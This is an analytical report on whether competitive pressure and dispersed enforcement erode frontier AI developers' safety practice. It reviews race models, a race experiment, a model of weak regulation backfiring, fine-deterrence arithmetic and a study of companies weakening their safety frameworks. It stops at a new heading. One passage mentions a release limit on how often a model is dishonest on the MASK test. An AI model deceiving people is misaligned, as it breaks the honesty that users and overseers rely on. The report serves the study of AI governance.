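# Whether decentralised enforcement and competitive pressure erode safety practice in AI development

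## The claim and what would test it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, do much of their safety work by choice. Before releasing a model, firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, ask people to attack its safeguards, and decide what protections to add. Many have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company will detect dangerous capabilities and respond to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes the frameworks of twelve companies.

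Many writers on AI policy expect safety work to decline where the law places few limits on developers, several bodies share enforcement, and nobody inside a company can stop a project on ethical grounds. They argue that each company will then trim its safety work to release before its rivals, and that these cuts will add up over the years. They usually propose a single strong regulator as the remedy.

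The claim has stronger and weaker versions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a proposal for compulsory insurance, says that "competition is driving a race to the bottom." *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) calls the race "a real risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a weaker claim still, that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind, for example by losing customers while they run extra tests. Only the first version describes something that has happened, and evidence for that is much harder to find than evidence that something could happen.

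*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, describes the mechanism. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, expecting to gain ground. Its competitors expect to lose ground, so they cut testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but all of them invest less in safety than they would have preferred. Formal race models, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), and a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), examine this situation in detail.

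### Four links

As a causal claim, the argument joins four statements:

1. Decline: safety practice has declined.
2. Pressure: competitive pressure caused the decline.
3. Permission: dispersed enforcement and thin ethics review allowed it.
4. Remedy: more centralised enforcement would have prevented it.

Someone can accept any of these links and reject the next. Safety work might shrink because a company lost its best safety staff to illness or boredom. Competition might cause a decline that a single regulator would also have missed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about the much longer chains from an AI failure to a catastrophe: "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." Anyone who goes straight from the fact that AI companies are racing to the conclusion that a central regulator would fix the problem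 skips three of the four links.

Safety practice means what a developer does to find and reduce the harm its models may cause, as distinct from what it promises or publishes. For example, Meta's exercises for anticipating how people might misuse its models are safety practice, but the document describing them is not. Outsiders mostly see the documents, which is a recurring difficulty in this report.

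Erosion is a decline in safety practice over time, relative either to the developer's own past or to the growing risk of its models. If a developer used to give outside testers six weeks with each new model and now gives them two, its practice has eroded relative to its past. Practice has also eroded, relative to risk, if the developer still gives testers six weeks but the model can now do far more that needs testing.

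Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, users, staff or influence if a rival releases first. Ethics review is the examination of a project by people with the authority to question, change or stop it on ethical grounds.

In a permissive regime, a developer may train and release a model without approval and has few binding safety duties. The United States is an example. As of September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws require developers to disclose information, but not to obtain a licence before releasing a model.

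Decentralised enforcement means that several bodies share the power to police developers, with overlaps, gaps or both. The same three laws are an example. Each state's attorney general enforces that state's law, and private citizens cannot sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under centralised enforcement, one body holds the main power to police a given set of developers or products.

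### Weak rules, weak enforcement and many enforcers

Complaints about lax regulation often run together conditions that have different causes and different cures.

A rule can be weak because it requires little or carries a small penalty. California's law caps civil penalties at $1 million, while New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The heavier duties in all three state laws fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, and strict enforcement by a single national agency would not change that percentage.

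A rule can also be strict on paper and weakly enforced. Research on labour standards by Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati found that developing countries compete for investment less by rewriting their labour laws than by enforcing them less vigorously, so comparing only the statutes would miss most of the competition.

Rules that many bodies enforce need not have either fault. Three attorneys general could each bring a case over the same concealed incident, and a company that persuades one to drop it would still face the other two. Or each could assume that another will act. Which of these happens is an empirical question. The permission link holds only if the number of enforcers made a difference while the rules, budgets and penalties stayed about the same. The United States combines light rules with several enforcers, so American evidence alone will rarely be enough to separate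 their effects.

### Races between governments

"Race to the bottom" also refers to a contest between governments, and people confuse this older meaning with the contest between companies. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, traces the American version through corporate law. A company may incorporate in a state where it does little business, and that state collects fees and taxes from it. In 1974 the law professor William Cary described a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". In 2016 franchise taxes, entity fees and corporate income taxes supplied 31 percent of Delaware's net budgetary revenue. Managers choose where to incorporate, so states have reason to protect them from lawsuits and takeovers, to the detriment of shareholders. In environmental law, the people harmed are outside the company. A state that relaxes its pollution limits keeps the jobs, while some of the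 pollution spreads to neighbouring states.

AI looks more like the environmental case, since many of the possible harms fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. But races between governments have been rarer than the theory suggests. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and identified two conditions for such a race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. They concluded that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances", and that where rules do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation.

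Strict rules can also spread to places with weaker ones. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, and told Ma and Woods (2022) on American public radio that his prime example is the state's regulation of car emissions. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain that a carmaker must redesign its cars to sell in a large, strict market, and that building one design for every market is cheaper than building two. Once it has paid for the redesign, the company gains if its own government adopts the strict standard too, because rivals that sell only at home must then catch up. In the 1980s, German carmakers already exported cars to the United States that met stricter limits, which strengthened Germany's push for tighter limits across the European Community.

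It is doubtful that the effect is general. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked beyond cars to overall spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California". The effect seems to depend on a product that is traded across borders and a market too big for producers to abandon.

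Frontier AI has both decentralised enforcement and competitive pressure, but early signs suggest that the states that have legislated are not racing to the bottom. California passed its law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act at first differed markedly, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a rapid "Sacramento Effect". Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York's text often copies California's word for word. Illinois then went further by requiring independent audits of large developers.

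New York's part in this fits Magnuson's own theory better than Vogel's. Magnuson argues that states often race to the middle by copying an existing law, because others have tried it, companies know it, it works alongside neighbouring laws, and a state that stays close to the others is less likely to provoke Congress into overriding it. The last reason matters here because the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records. States that copy each other in this way agree on a standard, but it may be a mediocre one.

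A race between governments would explain how permissive regulation comes about, but it would not be direct evidence of how companies compete under that regulation. Legislatures could tighten their laws every year while developers cut their testing, or loosen them while developers test more.

### Why a company might compete on safety

The link between competitive pressure and weaker safety practice assumes that safety work puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, but sometimes it helps a company compete. Scholars who believe in a race to the top, Magnuson reports, argue that a food company that moves somewhere with no health code saves money but also signals to customers that its food may be unsafe. By the same reasoning, foreign companies list their shares on American exchanges and accept stricter rules to reassure investors.

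Grey and Segerie apply this to medicines. Drug makers compete fiercely and want to reach the market early, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators refuse drugs without adequate trials, injured patients can sue, and doctors and insurers prefer products with a proven record. They argue that AI developers face little of this pressure, because most AI applications need little or no regulatory approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe a model is.

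Fear of a backlash may also give developers some reason to maintain safety practices. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. The participant suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurer and police one another through it.

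The effect of competition depends largely on who is harmed when safety work is poor. A business customer notices if a model leaks its data or deletes its files, and can switch to another developer. The same customer has no particular reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Competition could therefore improve some safety practices while eroding others, and a single "safety" score would hide both changes.

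### The evidence each link needs

Showing that safety practice has declined requires measuring the same companies in the same way at several dates. A ranking from a single year cannot show a decline, however low the scores. The measurements should also cover what companies actually do, on which there is little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the shortage of outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks to the newness of most frameworks, scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits. Improvements should be counted too. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold.

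To show that competitive pressure erodes safety practice, a study needs a comparison group of developers, products or periods with less pressure that are otherwise much alike. If safety testing shrinks just as fast where no rival is close, rivals are not the reason. The study also has to measure the kind of pressure the theory describes. Perkins and Neumayer criticise earlier studies of the California effect for using a country's overall openness to trade, when the theory concerns trade with strict countries in the product at issue. They therefore counted car exports and took account of how strict each destination was. A study of AI would make the same mistake if it showed only that the industry had become more competitive and that some safety measure had fallen. A better test would measure how close a rival's release was when a company made a particular decision about testing. The result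 would still be a correlation, and internal records of why the company made that decision would add a good deal.

Testing the permission and remedy links requires variation in enforcement that companies did not choose. If cautious companies settle under strict regulators, those regulators will look effective even if they changed nothing. Start dates and size thresholds can help, because companies have little control over them. The state laws' $500 million revenue threshold is one example, and Illinois's audit requirement will allow a comparison of safety practice before and after it begins in 2028. Comparing states is less useful, because a developer that offers its models nationwide is subject to all three laws at once, which leaves no similar developer outside the laws to compare it with. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's peculiarities can obscure any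 pattern. Older industries with many more firms allow cleaner comparisons, but the findings may not apply to AI.

Ethics review needs a similar test, comparing projects reviewed by people with the power to stop them against similar projects that were not. The remedy link needs further evidence because it concerns something that did not happen. Its defenders have to show that a central body would have had the information, staff and will to act. This can't be assumed, because a lone regulator can also slide into normalisation of deviance, in which breaches of a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

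### Other explanations for an apparent decline

A company may drop a safety test because it has learned that the danger is smaller than it feared, or that the test didn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. A checklist would then record a decline even though practice had improved. If better knowledge is the reason, the company should be able to produce the finding, and developers under little competitive pressure should drop the test too.

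A lower score may instead reflect a change in grading. Graders add questions, raise the standard for a pass, or start to count only what a company publishes, so a developer can lose marks without changing its practices. Scoring the old documents again by the new rules is a tedious but simple way to correct for this.

The effect of company age is harder to account for. A small research laboratory with no product can tolerate long delays. Ten years later the same organisation has customers, investors and several thousand employees, and its habits would probably have changed even without rivals. Age and competition tend to rise together in this industry, so separating their effects might require comparing companies that reached the same age under different degrees of competition, because comparing one company's earlier and later practices cannot do it.

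Then there is the growth of capabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. On an invented scale, let control rise from 8 to 10 while capability rises from 10 to 16. The gap grows from 2 to 6, although safety work has increased. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is a way of thinking and nobody can yet calculate with it. It does show how erosion relative to risk can occur without a single cut.

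Whether this counts against the pressure link depends on why capabilities grew so fast. If they would have grown as quickly with one developer as with six, competition did not cause the widening gap. If rivalry sped them up, competitive pressure caused the erosion by making models more dangerous faster than anyone could learn to test them. A search for companies that cut their safety budgets would not detect this.

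## Models and an experiment on developers racing each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the pressure link, the claim that competition makes developers cut safety work. Later authors have added budgets, regulators and the passage of time. Two researchers have also run an experiment in which people played a simple race for money.

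### Racing to the precipice

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 1 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.1, which scores 0.6.

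The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. A team that drops all precautions gains one point on its score, which can decide almost any race when µ is 0.5 but fairly few when µ is 10.

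Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning pays s on average, while a rival's win pays s(1 − e), so winning is worth an extra se. The cut therefore gains the team εse/µ. It also costs ε/n, because the team wins one race in n and then runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Gain and cost balance when

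s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When µ and e both equal 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium becomes

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, but it may still be careless. Writing K for en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when it is not.

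If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap ∆ between the top two matters. The runner-up could overtake a leader with safety level s by cutting its own level to just below s − ∆. Its expected utility would then be about s − ∆, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or full safety if ∆ is larger than e. A leader therefore takes less care when its rival is close behind. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the chance is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

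Setting µ = 2 in these formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model. More rivals usually raise it, but they can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two. If every team knows all the capabilities, the same change raises the risk from about 10 percent to 22 percent.

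Total ignorance is always the safest case, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, so the abstract's summary that more knowledge means more danger is too simple. For two teams with e = 0.1 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 70 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 19 percent if all capabilities are public. A team that can't see its rivals' capabilities has reason to fear that extra care would let a weaker, more reckless team win, and this keeps precautions low even among teams that hardly mind losing. The information in the model concerns only capabilities, so the model has no bearing on whether developers should publish their safety tests.

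A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, because it would gain nothing by cutting precautions. The model therefore compares racing with not racing, and competition causes the entire difference. But this result follows from the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that there is one prize, and that no customer, court or regulator prefers a careful developer. The model shows that the proposed link between competitive pressure and weaker safety is coherent, and that its strength should depend on how close the rivals are and how much they mind losing. It cannot show that real developers are in such a race.

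The model also doesn't show safety declining over time, because each team chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in a longer race the teams would lower their precautions step by step until they reached the equilibrium, but they don't model those steps.

### More firms, more money and more time

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

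There is also a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm that had dropped out just as much. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is one possible explanation for why executives who warn of disaster still spend billions on development.

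Extra money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical value. With few firms it can lower the risk, since each firm can then afford more safety work, but with many firms it raises the risk. Measuring competitive pressure by investment in AI therefore mixes the number of rivals with the size of their budgets. These can affect risk in opposite directions, so they need to be measured separately.

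Models that let firms react to each other over time can also reverse Armstrong and colleagues' result on secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a cautious pace, probably because sustained restraint depends on each firm seeing whether the other is restrained too, which isn't possible in a game with a single move. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others and start to produce profit and risk. This matters for real laboratories because a rival's latest public model may be a poor guide to how close the race is.

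### An experiment with 338 players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had paid volunteers play a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 people who played online in pairs, each acting as a technology company.

In each round, both players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Unsafe also has a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tie split the prize.

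The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent and the winner chose Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance is 30 percent. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the participant's group.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, even though the expected payoff for two players who always chose Unsafe fell from about 27 units each at 60 percent to 7 at 90 percent.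 Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each.

Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing how people played. That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and the difference from the other groups only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 10 percent group also played months later, and about 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. When the analysis controlled for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

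The paper's title refers to results from an exploratory analysis, which Domingos and Han designed after the registered predictions had failed. A rival's Unsafe move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

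The registered form of the analysis allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play. The estimated effect of the rival's last move then falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect that certain pairs were more reckless than others throughout.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The hypothesis that falling behind drives unsafe development is reasonable to test in the next experiment, but this one doesn't establish it.

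A larger problem for the link between competitive pressure and unsafe choices is that the experiment did not vary competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize for beating them, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. Without a non-racing group, the study cannot show that racing makes people less careful. Some players may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round. A useful follow-up would keep the round payments and the risk of a setback, but give some participants a fixed prize for finishing and no rival.

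A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, who lost money, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model harms everyone. Because losers faced no setback, players could avoid risk by staying behind on purpose. In Domingos and Han's simulation of the game, the strategy that does best at 90 percent is to play Safe first and then copy the rival. Against a rival who plays Unsafe, this leaves a player half a step behind and out of danger. In the AI race, coming second does not protect a developer from the winner's mistakes.

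*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) did vary the number of competitors, using language models as players in races of two to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could reproduce the rules but made errors tracking the race or calculating their expected payoffs, so the study is better evidence about language models than about the people who run AI companies.

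### How a weak rule can lower safety

None of these races has a regulator in it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, bring one in, and show that a weak rule can leave a product less safe than no rule at all. Their model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and an adapter, which turns it into a product for a particular use, such as a tool for hospitals. The game runs in four steps:

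1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The developer builds its model to some level of safety and pays for the work.
3. The adapter raises the level further, at its own expense, or walks away.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two companies share the revenue. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, from an earlier draft by Laufer and colleagues, the product's revenue equals its final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue evenly and there is no rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the adapter adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each company gets 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

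Now the regulator requires the adapter to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the market already delivers. Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the adapter would add only its usual share and the product would end up at 0.25. With the rule, the adapter must raise safety to 0.49 or leave the market. Doing so costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the adapter goes ahead for a tiny profit. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety and earns 0.245, up from 0.1875. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

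The drop can be bigger with an even split, where by the same arithmetic a minimum of 0.4 for the adapter alone would cut final safety by a fifth. Any such minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375 the developer does better by carrying on as before. From 0.5 upwards the rule cannot backfire, because it requires at least the level the market would have reached. Rules that bind only the developer do not backfire in the model either.

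Stronger rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1, final safety doubles, and each company keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The companies could not achieve this by agreement, because the adapter moves last and would profit by doing less than it promised once the developer had done its extra share. The developer can foresee this, so it would not do the extra work. A rule that binds both companies stops the adapter from doing less, which gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, provided it also covers the firms they depend on.

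Both results assume that safety earns money. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is possible whenever costs follow this squared pattern and the market would pay both companies to invest in safety as well as performance. If customers pay nothing for a safeguard, the companies provide none without a rule, so a weak rule cannot reduce it. Backfiring is therefore more plausible for safeguards that customers will pay for than for those that mainly protect other people.

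The model's main lesson for the permission link is that it matters which company a rule binds. The model does not test decentralised enforcement, because it has only one regulator. "Weak" in the paper's title means a low minimum, which the regulator enforces with strict penalties. The model also has only one developer, and Laufer and colleagues leave rivalry between developers to later work.

### When a fine deters

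Real penalties are seldom certain. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to skip a safety test that the law requires. It gains g by releasing earlier, faces a probability p that someone finds out, and pays a fine F if they do. If it cares only about average profit, skipping the test pays when

g > pF.

Competitive pressure raises g, since an earlier release is worth more when a rival is about to launch. Enforcement affects p, and the law sets F. The pressure link therefore affects the permission link, because a fine that deterred a developer with no close rival may no longer deter it once it has one, even if the law and the regulator haven't changed.

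If skipping a test lets a developer release a model earlier, and the earlier release is worth $40 million, a $1 million fine is unlikely to deter it. With one agency catching a tenth of violations, the expected fine is $100,000, and the gain is 400 times larger. Even if the agency caught every violation, the developer would keep $39 million. The fine in this example equals the cap in California's law, but the value of the earlier release and the detection rate are invented.

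If two agencies enforce the same rule and each independently catches a tenth of violations, the chance that both miss a violation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so detection rises to 0.19. But each agency may assume that the other is watching and let its own detection rate fall to 0.04. The chance that both miss a violation is then 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so detection drops to about 0.08, below the single agency's rate. The table assumes that the developer pays only one fine, however many agencies catch it.

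| Who enforces | Chance of detection | Expected fine if F = $1m | Fine needed to deter a $40m gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 0.10 | $100,000 | $400m |
| Two independent agencies | 0.19 | $190,000 | $211m |
| Two agencies that rely on each other | 0.08 | $78,400 | $510m |

Dispersing enforcement can therefore help or harm. The two agencies do better than the single agency even if both are somewhat lax, as long as each catches more than about 5 percent of violations. It is harder to ensure that they detect violations independently. If both learn about violations only from the same system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the second agency will add little.

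The number of enforcers changes the developer's decision only if the penalty is between about $211 million and $510 million. At $1 million, all three arrangements fall far short of deterring the developer, and merging the agencies or adding a third would make no practical difference. At $300 million, two independent agencies deter the developer but a single agency does not. At $450 million, a single agency is enough, but two that rely on each other are not. Penalties in the hundreds of millions need not be fines, because F covers everything a developer loses when it is caught, including customers, money spent on lawsuits, and sales of a model it has to withdraw.

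## Three measurements of how company safety commitments changed

The race models show how competition could make companies cut safety work, but not whether companies have done so. Three groups have tried to measure something close to such cuts. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. A team from several American universities scores how much companies disclose about their models, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks experts to grade companies' safety work. All three report a decline, but they disagree about which companies declined most, and the size of each decline depends heavily on the counting method.

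### Changes to the text of safety frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of them had released at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". The comparison produced 710 entries, 173 of them commitments that appeared only in the newer text.

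A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone doesn't count. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, once set a danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version refers to "historical rates" and gives no number, which Zhu codes as a weakening. xAI used to accept a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with a criterion that has no number.

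Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75 percent), the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

| Company | Revisions compared | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
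| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

(Zhu's tables disagree by one change at Google DeepMind, so these rows give 307 changes to existing commitments, not 306.)

The 75 percent figure excludes the 173 additions. If they are included, weakenings make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48 percent. It is hard to say which figure is fairer, because a new promise to run a whistleblower hotline does not offset a lost promise to let outsiders test a model, but it would also be odd to call Meta's revision a retreat when it added 57 commitments and weakened 11. Of the roughly 537 commitments in the older texts, companies weakened or removed about 43 percent, strengthened 14 percent and left the rest unchanged.

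Zhu also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as the loss of a promise to stop training a dangerous model. Zhu codes a change as a weakening even if it strengthened the commitment in another respect. Excluding those 54 mixed cases lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent. The tally is therefore good evidence of the direction in which companies changed their existing promises, but poor evidence of how far.

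Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have published two each. Two large rewrites by Anthropic account for 45 percent of the weakenings. Without Anthropic, the overall share falls to 67 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one company. The totals exclude seven other revisions, six of them Anthropic's. Zhu traced one of these separately and found only five material changes, four of them weakenings, among 61 commitments. Five of the twelve developers had no second labelled version, so the result leaves them out, even if their testing changed.

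Zhu's main interest is whether a reader could learn about a change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. If the account identifies a change and its direction, the change is announced. If it names only the commitment, or the type of commitment, the change is partly announced. If it does neither, the change is silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify, and it has two forms:

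strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

When OpenAI replaced the first, beta version of its framework, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57 percent (24/42) on the strict measure, which includes the partly announced ones, and 24 percent (10/42) on the lenient measure, which excludes them. One unannounced change replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that lets OpenAI decide when to use outside evaluators. This change does not appear in any of the changelog's twelve items.

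Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate is 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework, but they fully identify only 28 of the 86 material changes. A marked-up copy would have shown all 86. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five other revisions but not for this one, its largest.

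Under the strict standard, 70 percent of weakenings are silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference is statistically significant if each change is independent of the others, but they probably aren't, since changes in the same revision tend to resemble each other. The gap points the same way in seven of the eight revisions, which is stronger evidence that it is real. Under the lenient standard, however, the figures are nearly the same, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings but describe them more vaguely.

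Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a first pass through all 710 entries, then checked 244 individually and a sample of 45 from the rest. The sample contained one error. Three fresh runs of the model differed from Zhu's coding often enough that Zhu re-examined 249 entries. The share of weakenings barely changed, going from 77 to 75 percent, and the strict rate went from 67 to 64 percent. But the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, because Zhu recoded dozens of changes from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on one judgement about what counts as a mention.

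Zhu was the only human who coded the commitments, and had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested. All the model coders were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. There is no sign that this biased the results, but having a lawyer independently code fifty commitments would be a better check than adding another model.

A company can also rewrite a promise without changing what it does. Anthropic's framework used to call for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, or when six months' worth of improved training and testing methods had accumulated. Version 3.0 replaces these triggers with a risk report every three to six months. Zhu codes this as a weakening, yet Anthropic may assess its models as often as before, or more often. Conversely, a developer that halved its testing team but left its framework untouched would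 show no change. The study measures only promises, because Zhu left out system cards, which describe the tests on particular models.

### What companies disclose

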